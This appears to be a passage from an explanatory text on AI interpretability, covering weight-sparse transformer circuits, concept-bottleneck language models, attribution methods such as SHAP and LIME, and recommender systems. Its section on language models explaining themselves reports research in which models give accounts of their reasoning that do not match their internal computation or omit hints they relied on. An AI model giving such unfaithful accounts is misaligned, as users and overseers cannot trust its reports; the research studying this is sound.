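The method adds one operation to normal training. After each update, the computer keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with all the weights, and the number kept falls gradually over the first half. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The researchers also restrict the network's activity so that only about a quarter of the values at each point are nonzero.

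#### Measuring how readable the result is

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. In one, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text, which determines whether ".add" or "+=" should come next.

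For each task, the researchers used pruning to look for the smallest part of the model that could do it alone. They gave a switch to each node, their term for a neuron or a channel that reads or writes information. Turning a switch off froze the node at its average value over the training text. In a second round of training, they adjusted the switches to leave as few nodes on as possible while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

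The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights between them, called edges, form the circuit for that task. A circuit's size is its number of edges. The measure of interpretability is the average circuit size over the 20 tasks, and smaller circuits count as more interpretable.

#### The circuit that closes a string

Programmers call a piece of text in quotation marks a string. The circuit that closes one has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works like this:

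1. When the model reads an opening quotation mark, two neurons in an early layer respond. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. At the point where the string should end, an attention step in a later layer looks for earlier tokens on which the quote detector was active. It finds the opening mark and ignores the words in between.
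3. The same attention step copies the recorded type to the current position.
4. A positive number raises the probability of a closing double quote, and a negative one raises the probability of a single quote.

A person can remember this rule after reading it once. The circuit's components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them, so even here some components also have other functions.

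The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake. To determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for "open bracket" over all the text so far. The researchers therefore expected a long list to dilute the signal and cause the model to leave out the second bracket. This happened in both the complete model and the pruned one. Long lists also caused the mistake in ordinary dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

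#### What sparsity costs

At the same loss, a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than a dense model's. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but text prediction worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both, because those weights could then be distributed among more possible connections during training.

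Sparse models look promising for readability at scale, but they need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Modern chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered nonzero weights don't fit into such blocks. On an Nvidia H100, the units that multiply these blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs only about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues think some of this inefficiency can be reduced, but that sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

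They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, leogao (2025) wrote that the method will probably never be used directly to train leading models. The researchers hope to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, from 2020, and learn general lessons from it.

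Sparse models might also help explain dense ones. The researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that convert its internal activity into that of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the "quote type" signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became more likely to choose the other quotation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) lists this as one of two ways around the inefficiency of sparse models, along with more efficient training.

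### Circuits that misdescribe the model

Pruning can also produce a neat circuit that does not show how the full model works. A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three language tasks, but only some did on the third. The circuits also looked easy to interpret.

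The next test used a nonsense task. In the real version, the model had to continue a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "she" for a female name or "he" for a male one. The nonsense version replaced "she" with "when" and "he" with "is". No training text would have taught the model this rule, yet pruning found a circuit that followed it with more than 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task. Finding a circuit by pruning therefore doesn't by itself show that the model uses that circuit.

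This can happen because pruning changes thousands of values at once. With so many possible combinations, a search can find one whose side effects happen to produce the desired answer. The search selects parts that work when the rest of the model is frozen, and those parts may do something else when the whole model is running.

The replication found several cases of this:

- In the full model, an attention step looked back at the person's name to choose the pronoun. The pruned version gave equal attention to every word, and relied on other nodes that responded only to names.
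- One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but did not do so in the full one.
- In sentences with two people of opposite sex, pruning often found a circuit that seemed to choose the pronoun by the wrong person, which gives the right answer as long as the sexes differ. When both people had the same sex, these circuits failed, while the full model was right 81% of the time.

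Unlike the original, the replication set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average values, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The researcher later thought averages might have been better, although the circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name.

Gao and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They wrote that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness, and they checked that deleting a circuit from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task. That check shows that the circuit's nodes matter for the task, but not that they play the roles shown in the diagram.

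The critique does not undermine sparse training itself. It affects the bracket result least, because the researchers used the circuit to predict a failure and then observed it in the unpruned model. The 16-fold figure is less reliable as a measure of understanding, because nobody yet knows whether the advantage would be as large with a pruning method that rejected unfaithful circuits.

#### Testing one weight at a time

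Later work avoids some of these problems by removing much less of the model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a single weight to zero and noted which predictions changed. An AI model then wrote a short rule for when that weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking".

To test the rule, they restored the weight only where it should matter according to the rule. The rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid no more than 25%. They repeated the test on ten samples of text the AI had not seen.

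| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the version of the study for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, gives higher shares, 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These figures match the results of a less strict test on a single sample. Sparse training helps a great deal by either test, but most surviving weights still have no reliable short description, and a description of when a weight matters doesn't explain what it contributes.

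An explanation can also be incomplete because a model may have several routes to the same answer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits of 20 neurons for 16 story prompts. On average, the circuits gave the right word almost exactly the same probability as the full model did. Deleting a circuit from the full model usually cut that probability to less than a fifth of its original value, but in 5 of the 16 cases more than a fifth remained. Those five circuits could be mistaken for complete explanations because they were enough to produce the word, even though the full model had other routes to it.

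### A large language model with named concepts

Steerling-8B applies the concept bottleneck to a language model with 8 billion parameters. It leaves the transformer's weights dense and makes the final step readable, which takes far less compute. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (February 2026) presents it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it produces to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data.

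The first obstacle was the lack of a suitable list of concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that took hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and used those concepts to label over a trillion tokens of training text.

The model places a concept module between the transformer and the output. The module splits the transformer's internal state into a sum of contributions from named concepts, an unnamed part that captures what those concepts don't cover, and a remainder. Since the output scores are also sums, a user can see exactly how much each concept raised or lowered the score of a given word. Developers can weaken a concept without retraining the model, and the output changes accordingly.

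#### The measured cost

The module accounts for 4% of the model's parameters. On average, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of open models of similar size on standard benchmarks, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because the other models had the advantage of more computing power and Steerling-8B, unlike most of them, generates text by filling in masked tokens, a method called diffusion.

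Madsen and colleagues made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the module adds a small overhead that stays fixed as models grow. If so, this is far less than the overhead of weight sparsity, which is a factor of at least 100.

Their own curves may be unreliable for larger models. Extended to unlimited computing power, they predict a much lower loss for models with concepts than for those without (1.19 against 1.86 for the standard type of language model). It would be surprising for a restriction to help that much. The researchers suspect that the long list of concepts overburdened the smallest models, which made the later improvement look too steep. Steerling-8B's actual loss was 2.72, higher than the 2.61 forecast from the small models.

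#### How much a reader can name

Madsen and colleagues also found that interpretability improved with scale. Larger models identified concepts more accurately and passed more of each prediction through the concept module. In Steerling-8B, that share was 0.876 out of 1, but the module includes the unnamed part, so the share a reader could name may be lower. The concepts scored 3.77 out of 5 for how well they matched related words.

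The company made these measurements itself, and they don't show whether a named concept carries extra information, as "curved beak" did in the bird models. The transformer that computes how active each concept is is still an ordinary dense network. A user who asks why the model chose the word "loan" could learn that a concept for banking raised the word's score, but would need another method to find out how the transformer activated that concept.

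## Why a single prediction is hard to explain

Steerling-8B has a final step that a user can read, but few other deep networks do, so developers usually rely on post-hoc explanations. CK wanted a local explanation because her complaint was about a single refusal. But "why did I get this output?" can have several correct answers for the same person, and those answers can conflict.

### Sufficient reasons, counterfactuals and attributions

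Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal whose editors let a machine reject papers. One author learns that the machine rejects every paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Those two facts are a *sufficient reason*, a set of facts about the case that guarantees the output. All the facts together are always a sufficient reason, so only short ones are informative. Another author learns that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have got the paper accepted. This is a *counterfactual*, a change to the input that changes the output. People usually want the smallest such change.

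An *attribution* divides the credit for an output among the input variables, for example −30 points for debts and +10 for income. The best-known way to divide it comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to share winnings among players who cooperate. Let v(S) be the average prediction when the variables in the set S have this person's values and the rest have values drawn from the population. If S is empty, v(S) is the average over everyone. If S contains every variable, v(S) is the person's own prediction. Now add the person's values one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of variable i is the average change in v when its turn comes:

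φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out variable i. There are n variables, of which |S| are in the set. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. The Shapley values of all the variables add up to the difference between the person's prediction and the average prediction.

### One patient, several correct answers

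The earlier example had two medicines that each work alone but cancel each other out. For a patient who takes both, the network predicts 0, meaning that she will not recover.

The only sufficient reason is that she takes A and B. Knowing just that she takes A doesn't settle the prediction, because patients who take only A recover. There are two counterfactuals of the same size, stopping A and stopping B, and nothing in the network favors one over the other. (A doctor might choose by side effects or price.)

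Attributions depend on the method. The simplest method uses the gradient, the slope of the output at the patient's own values. If the network also accepts fractional doses, a small increase in the dose of either medicine lowers the prediction by the same amount, so each medicine gets an attribution of −1.

Shapley values depend on whom the patient is compared with. If she is compared with the average patient, the prediction starts at 0.5. It stays at 0.5 when we learn that she takes A, since half the patients who take A also take B, and falls to 0 when we learn that she also takes B. The medicine considered last gets −0.5 and the other gets 0, so each gets −0.25 when averaged over both orders. If she is compared with a patient who takes neither medicine, the prediction starts at 0, rises to 1 with the first medicine and falls back to 0 with the second. Each medicine gets +1 in one order and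 −1 in the other, which averages to 0.

| Attribution | Medicine A | Medicine B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | −1 |
| Shapley, against the average patient | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Shapley, against a patient who takes neither | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley, against a patient who takes only A | 0 | −1 |

These numbers are all correct, since each method measures something different. But a patient who sees two zeros could easily conclude that the medicines don't matter, even though stopping either one would change the prediction from 0 to 1.

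Giving credit to groups of variables would avoid this. The earlier formula for these medicines does so with its separate term for taking both. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single variables fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated variables, and that attributions to groups can succeed. Choosing the groups is difficult because 20 variables can form more than a million of them.

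### How hard these answers are to compute

Anyone can try all four combinations of two yes/no variables, but 100 such variables have about 10³⁰ combinations, too many for even a computer to try without a shortcut. Barceló and colleagues studied whether a shortcut exists for three kinds of model with yes/no inputs and outputs: linear models with a cut-off, decision diagrams (which include decision trees but also allow branches to rejoin), and ReLU networks with hidden layers.

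| Question about one prediction | Linear model | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these facts fix it? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that fixes it? | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many possible cases with these facts get a "yes"? | #P-complete | Fast | #P-complete |

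"Fast" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For NP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but no fast method can always find one unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. For coNP-complete problems, a "no" is easy to check because one exception refutes the claim that certain facts fix the output. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder, because the computer has to search through sets of facts and look for exceptions to each set. The #P-complete problems involve counting, and researchers believe they are harder than all the others.

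Single predictions from linear models are easier to explain because the variables can be ranked by how much changing each one would alter the score. Suppose an applicant is five points short of approval, and changing one of three facts about her would add 4, 3 or 1 points. She needs at least two changes, and the top two would add 7 points. The same ranking identifies the smallest set of facts that guarantees her rejection whatever the others are. In a neural network, the effect of changing one fact depends on the others, so there is no fixed ranking.

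Even a decision tree may give an applicant a longer explanation than necessary. Her path through the tree is a sufficient reason for the outcome, and she can read it at once, but a shorter one may exist because other branches may lead to the same outcome. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete, even for trees.

These results hold for networks with only a few layers, so they don't show that deeper networks are harder to explain. A finer analysis by Barceló and colleagues suggests that they are. If an unproved assumption holds and the weights have limited precision, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

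#### What hardness does not rule out

These worst-case results imply that no method can be exact and fast for every network, but a particular network may be easy, for instance if it ignores all but three variables. The results don't measure human understanding, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. For the earlier linear model with 10,000 variables, for example, a computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason, but that reason may contain thousands of facts.

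Developers can also accept an explanation that may not be the smallest possible. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) uses software that proves facts about networks to find sets of pixels that are enough to determine a network's label for a traffic sign. The software has a time limit and looks for a set from which no pixel can be dropped, although a smaller set may exist elsewhere in the picture.

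An explanation that allows exceptions can be harder to find than one that doesn't. A developer might accept facts that fix the output in, say, 95% of cases. For decision trees, according to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), finding a set of facts from which none can be dropped is fast if the set must always fix the output, but NP-hard if it only has to do so with a given probability.

Counterfactuals are also hard to approximate. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) score a counterfactual by adding the size of the change to how far the new prediction falls from the desired one. They prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a score within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. This holds for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer and yes/no inputs, and for ensembles of trees.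 Much less is known about continuous inputs such as income.

Artelt and colleagues don't think this makes counterfactuals useless. They recommend looking for a reasonable one instead of the best, and note that the rules of thumb in current software often give useful results. But the applicant bears the risk. She might be told to cut her debts by €5,000 when €1,000 would have been enough, and she has no way to find out.

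#### Interactions again

Interactions between variables make single predictions take more computation to explain, just as they make a whole model hard to read. For networks built as additive models, the number of checks needed to find the smallest sufficient reason grows only in proportion to the number of variables. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that adding interactions makes this problem as hard as it is for general networks, even if each interaction involves at most a fixed number of variables.

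The problem becomes manageable again if the variables fall into small groups that don't interact with each other. Refaeli and colleagues trained such models on nine tabular data sets. On one about home equity loans, the smallest sufficient reason contained 21% of the variables on average and took about 12 minutes to find. A simpler method that drops one variable at a time kept 55% of the variables and took about 50 minutes. But these reasons guarantee the output only while the other variables stay close to the applicant's own values, which is a much weaker guarantee than the one about the rejected papers.

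Even an additive model's prediction can be hard to explain. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, show that Shapley values for the score itself are fast to compute when each variable has only a few possible values. A variable's Shapley value is the height of its curve for this person minus the curve's average height. If the model outputs a "yes" or "no" instead of a score, the same calculation becomes #P-complete. The cut-off makes the variables interact. For example, if approval takes two points and each of two facts is worth one, neither fact helps without the other. The calculation is manageable again if the weights are small whole numbers, as on many scorecards.

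### How LIME and SHAP approximate a model

The two most popular attribution methods work with any model whose predictions they can query. LIME (short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") fits a simple model around one person:

1. It makes many altered copies of the person's data, often about a thousand.
2. It asks the black box for a prediction for each copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
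4. It fits a linear model to the weighted predictions and reports that model's weights as the explanation.

The result depends on what counts as close. For the patient who takes both medicines, suppose the original data has a weight of 1, copies with one change have a weight of w and the copy with two changes has a weight of w². The best linear fit then gives each medicine

−(1 − w) / (1 + w)

If w is close to 0, the result is nearly −1, which is the gradient. With w = 0.5 it is −0.33, and with w = 1 it is 0. So a developer could report any number between −1 and 0 for the same patient and network just by changing the width of the neighborhood.

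SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations") estimates Shapley values. An exact calculation needs the average prediction for every possible set of variables, so for most models the software uses a sample of the sets. It also has to fill in the variables outside each set, usually with values from other people. If it ignores how variables are related, it may have the model make a prediction for a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The training data contained nobody like that, so that prediction means little, but it still affects the explanation.

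A developer can use a more complex local model than LIME's, such as a decision tree, but Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* that a simple stand-in may differ a lot from the black box, while an accurate one may be too complex to understand. Their method offers users several trees to choose from. A similar tree could be more accurate than one of these only by being more complex, or simpler only by being less accurate.

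### What an attribution leaves open

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), citing earlier work by Krishna and colleagues, report in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that attribution methods routinely disagree about which variables led to a prediction. The medicines example shows that methods can disagree without anyone making an error. This disagreement gives a lender some freedom, since whoever chooses the method and the comparison group also influences which reason the applicant hears.

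A refused applicant may want to use an attribution to decide what to change. Suppose the model uses only income. Income's Shapley value then has to equal her score minus the average score. If she scores 0.6 and the average is 0.4, income gets +0.2. The attribution would be +0.2 whether the model's score rises or falls with income around her current salary, so she can't tell from it whether earning more would help.

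Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this into a general result. It covers every attribution method with two properties:

- It is *complete*: the attributions add up to the person's prediction minus the average prediction for the comparison group.
- It is *linear*: if the model is additive, each variable gets the attribution that its own curve would get alone.

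SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope along a straight line from a comparison case to the person. Now suppose someone uses the attribution to judge whether the model's score falls as a variable increases near the person's value. For any rule they might use,

worst-case rate of detecting a fall ≤ worst-case rate of false alarms

A theorem shows that a feature's attribution can be no better than a coin flip for inferring how a model behaves near a particular person. The proof keeps the model's behavior near the person fixed and changes its behavior farther away to give the attribution any desired value. A ReLU network is flexible enough to allow this, but a linear model isn't, so the theorem doesn't apply to linear models.

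The theorem also describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. They tested whether attributions could show if the output was sensitive to a variable, and which direction of change in that variable would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, where the trained networks may have been nearly linear, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

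Shapley values can still be a sound way to share credit, but they can mislead people who read them as advice or as proof that a variable has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying clinical trials who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule did not affect the results. The two zeros for the medicines show how that inference can be wrong.

A more reliable approach is to change the variable and run the model again. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and an auditor wants to know whether changing one variable by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Five random tries detect such an effect with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, according to the formula in Bilodeau and colleagues' paper. For ten variables together, a probability of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. A lender can easily run its own model that many times,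 but an applicant can't do so without the lender's help.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer are more optimistic about attributions. They argue that if an explanation describes how a model uses its input variables, we should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. To test SHAP, they computed Shapley values for many people and plotted each variable's attribution against the variable's value. They averaged the points in 20 bins to get one curve per variable, then added up the curves to predict new cases. They tested LIME in almost the same way. They also tested partial dependence, which sets a variable to each possible value for everyone in the data and records the average prediction.

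They used 13 real data sets and four kinds of black box. On the data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, the average AUCs were:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted to the outcomes | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

The predictor rebuilt from SHAP nearly matches the additive model, which suggests that the explanations contain almost everything that a separate curve for each feature can express. The black box is still more accurate because it also uses interactions between features. Selbæk and Hammer think this favors a black box with explanations over the interpretable model Rudin recommends, since the lender keeps the extra accuracy and the explanations reveal almost as much as an interpretable model would.

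The same figures also support Rudin. An additive model performs slightly better than the predictor rebuilt from SHAP, and its curves describe exactly what it does. The explanations of the black box describe it only partly. When Selbæk and Hammer compared the rebuilt predictors with the black box's own predictions instead of the real outcomes, SHAP's accounted for about 80% of the variation and LIME's for 54%. (Rescaling LIME's curves raised this to 76%, so part of the problem was that LIME made effects too small.)

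The test also measures how well explanations work on average, so its result is weak evidence about any one person's explanation. SHAP gives each medicine −0.25 for patients who take both, but +0.25 for patients who take only one. Among patients who take A, these average to 0, so the curves are flat and the rebuilt predictor gives everyone 0.5, while the network gets every patient right. Real data is rarely this extreme, but an average curve works worst for people whose predictions depend on an unusual combination of facts. Selbæk and Hammer can therefore find little loss even though Bilodeau and colleagues find that SHAP is barely better than guessing at predicting what would happen if one person's data changed.

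Selbæk and Hammer also tested common measures of explanation quality by deliberately damaging explanations. Two measures that give higher scores to explanations focused on a few variables scored the damaged version higher about two-thirds of the time. A short list of reasons may therefore look better than a long one and still be wrong. Software can also introduce errors. For models that predict a number, the standard LIME program stores its weights twice, once with the signs reversed, so reading the wrong copy reverses the direction of every reason.

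### When a language model explains itself

A chatbot can explain its answer in plain language, without LIME or SHAP, but the explanation may not match how it computed the answer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out the last digit from 6 and 9. The only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the answer. When asked how it had got there, Claude instead described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

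Claude described a correct way to add, but not the one the network used. This is likely because Claude learned to describe addition from text people wrote, while training shaped the calculation separately. A user could not have noticed the difference, since the answer was right and the explanation made sense.

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This could be more faithful than an explanation given afterward, because the model reads its own earlier text while working toward the answer. Researchers often use hints to test whether the reasoning is faithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) added a sentence to a question in which the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. If the model gets the question wrong without the hint but gives the suggested answer with it, the hint probably changed its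 answer, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 test by Yanda Chen and colleagues found that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Other studies the paper cites found these models more faithful than models not trained to reason, though still far from reliable. Chen's figure comes from models that are more than a year old, so it may not hold for current ones.

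Hint tests may also make reasoning look less faithful than it is on harder tasks, because a model that has been given an answer doesn't need to work one out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. It also cites work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after its answer is fixed. The answer may therefore depend on only some of the steps in a piece of written reasoning.

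To test whether a step in a model's written reasoning affected its answer, researchers delete or reword the step and check whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the step probably didn't matter. But *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that the model might never write the edited text itself, so its output after the edit may not show what happened in the original. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes another test, which removes the knowledge behind a step from the model itself. The two kinds of test give related results, but neither can replace the other.

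A model's stated reasoning can also be true but incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* points out that a model may follow several internal paths at once and describe only one. If Claude had mentioned only the path that found the last digit, each statement could have been accurate, but the user still would not have known how it got from a last digit of 5 to the answer 95.

Some tests check a model's stated reasons without examining its internal steps. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factors that the model's explanation gave as decisive and prompting the model again. If the explanation attributes a loan refusal to the applicant's debts, researchers lower the debts in the prompt and check whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. Developers could also use such checks in training. Explanations from a model that passed them would show the applicant what she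 could change to get a different decision, even if the model's description of its own reasoning were as inaccurate as Claude's account of addition.

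## Why a personal recommendation is opaque to the person who receives it

A recommender system, the software that fills a social media feed or a shop's home page, picks a few items for each user out of millions. Explaining why it showed a particular video also means explaining why it didn't show the others, which the user never sees. A lender that refuses an application, by contrast, has to explain only one decision about one applicant.

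### One video's way into a feed

Suppose Ana opens the "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, and finds a video about baking bread from an account she doesn't follow. X has published much of the code behind this feed, so we can trace the video through the feed's three main stages.

The first stage gathers candidate posts. According to the description that X (2026) published with its code, one program collects recent posts from the accounts Ana follows and another searches everyone else's. The second program uses one model to turn Ana's past likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers and another to turn each post into a similar list, then keeps the posts whose lists best match hers. Filters then remove posts that are too old, that she has already seen or that contain words she has muted.

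*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the feed started from some 1,700 candidate posts. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2022) puts the number at about 500 for platforms in general. Ana can't see which posts the feed left out, or how close it came to leaving out the bread video.

The second stage scores the candidates. A transformer called Phoenix predicts how likely Ana is to take each of more than a dozen actions, from liking a post to reporting it. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. The weights in this table are among those X published in August 2026, as listed in the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). The probabilities are invented.

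| Action | Predicted probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the post | 10% | 0.4 | 0.040 |
| Reply | 0.5% | 5 | 0.025 |
| Like | 4% | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| Share by copying the link | 0.1% | 20 | 0.020 |
| Press "Not interested" | 0.05% | −43.2 | −0.022 |
| Report | 0.001% | −234 | −0.002 |
| Total | | | 0.081 |

(The real sum has more terms, including one for how long she is likely to look at the post.)

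These weights apply to the probability that a particular viewer will act, not to the number of people who have acted. After the release, some people misread them and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes, because 234 is 468 times 0.5. X added a note the next day to explain the correct reading. Reports are on average over a thousand times less likely than likes, so they need a large weight to have any effect.

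Ana sees none of these probabilities. The largest contribution comes from the 10% chance that she will open the post. X could truthfully tell her that it recommended the post because she might open it, but she would still want to know why X predicts that.

The third stage rearranges the results. X multiplies the score by 0.75 because Ana doesn't follow the account, which leaves 0.061. It also lowers the scores of further posts by an author already in the feed, and reorders posts so that neighboring ones differ. It moves some little-seen posts by small accounts up to roughly 15th or 16th place, using settings that depend partly on experiment groups.

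Phoenix scores each post without considering the other candidates, but the video's place in the feed also depends on their scores. With a score of 0.061, the video might come first on a quiet morning and not appear an hour later. Many recommenders also add some randomness, partly to find out how people react to items that few have seen. If the bread video reached Ana through a boost or a random draw, the actual reason for showing it has little to do with her.

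### Numbers that cannot serve as reasons

Recommendation systems have long worked by matching lists of numbers, and even the simplest version, matrix factorization, is hard to explain to a user. It starts with a table that has a row for every user, a column for every video, and whatever ratings users have given. Most cells are empty. The method gives each user and each video a short list of numbers, then predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions come close to the known ratings, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for.

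Suppose training gives Ana (0.9, −0.4) and the bread video (0.8, 0.5). The prediction is

0.9 × 0.8 + (−0.4) × 0.5 = 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52

The first number seems to be the reason for the high score, and a developer might be tempted to name it "interest in cooking". But each list is also a point on a plane, and a developer can turn the whole plane around its center without changing the prediction:

| Turn | Ana | Bread video | First product | Second product | Prediction |
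|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.9, −0.4) | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.72 | −0.20 | 0.52 |
| 45 degrees | (0.92, 0.35) | (0.21, 0.92) | 0.195 | 0.325 | 0.52 |
| 90 degrees | (0.4, 0.9) | (−0.5, 0.8) | −0.20 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

If the points for all users and videos are rotated by the same angle, the predictions stay the same, so developers can't tell from the ratings which version is right. The first number can raise a video's predicted rating in one version and lower it in another. Developers usually add a penalty for large numbers during training, but this doesn't identify the right version because rotating a point doesn't change its distance from the center. Forbidding negative numbers would rule out many of the angles, but it would also restrict the model.

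Turning the plane also preserves how close two videos are, which makes similarity a better basis for explaining a recommendation. Suppose Ana's list is the average of the lists for two videos she has watched, (1.0, 0.2) and (0.8, −1.0). Multiplying each by the bread video's list gives 0.90 for the first and 0.14 for the second, so Ana's score is half of each added together, 0.45 + 0.07 = 0.52. The reason "Because you watched the first video" would then account for most of the score, however the plane is turned.

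In practice, matrix factorization fits Ana's list to her ratings instead of averaging. If it uses a squared loss and the videos' lists are held fixed, developers can still divide her score exactly among the videos she has rated, but each video's share also depends on the rest of her history.

A shop that recommends what "people who bought this also bought" can state its whole rule. Suppose 30% of customers who bought a bread tin also bought a proofing basket, compared with 2% of all customers. The shop recommends the basket to anyone who buys the tin because the first figure is so much higher. Ana can understand this rule at once, but she can't check the figures without seeing other people's purchases, and the rule doesn't explain why people want both items.

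### What deep recommenders add

X's transformer processes Ana's past actions as a sequence instead of averaging them, and attention lets the effect of one action depend on the others. A bread recipe might count for more after three baking videos than after three videos about the price of wheat. Because her actions interact, like the two medicines in the earlier example, there is no single correct way to divide the score among them.

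Engineers used to design many of a recommender's input variables by hand. In the older code for X's feed, one such variable records whether an author has a paid verification badge. X reports that it has since removed all hand-designed input variables and most hand-written rules, and that a transformer learns from users' actions what is relevant to them. This simplifies the engineers' work but removes named quantities they could have used to explain a recommendation.

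Many newer systems also replace a video's arbitrary identification number with a learned code, called a semantic ID. One common way to make this code is to approximate the video's list of numbers in steps. For the bread video, at (0.8, 0.5), the closest point in a first set of reference points is entry 3, at (1, 0). Subtracting this point leaves (−0.2, 0.5), and the closest point to that in a second set is entry 7, at (0, 0.5). The video's code is then 3–7. A video at (0.9, −0.1) would also get a code that starts with 3.

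Computer vision researchers used such codes first, according to the tutorial *IDs That Mean Something* (2026). Recommenders now use them in two ways. Google, Meta and the Chinese video company Kuaishou have fed them into ranking models as input variables. In generative recommendation, a model produces the code of the next item piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. A video that nobody has watched yet can get a code from its content, so the model can apply what it has learned about similar videos.

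No person chose what group 3 contains, even though the code looks more meaningful than a random number. Items with similar codes may not be similar in a way users would recognize. *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* (2026) notes that developers build these codes in very different ways, and that how well each design keeps related items together is an open question.
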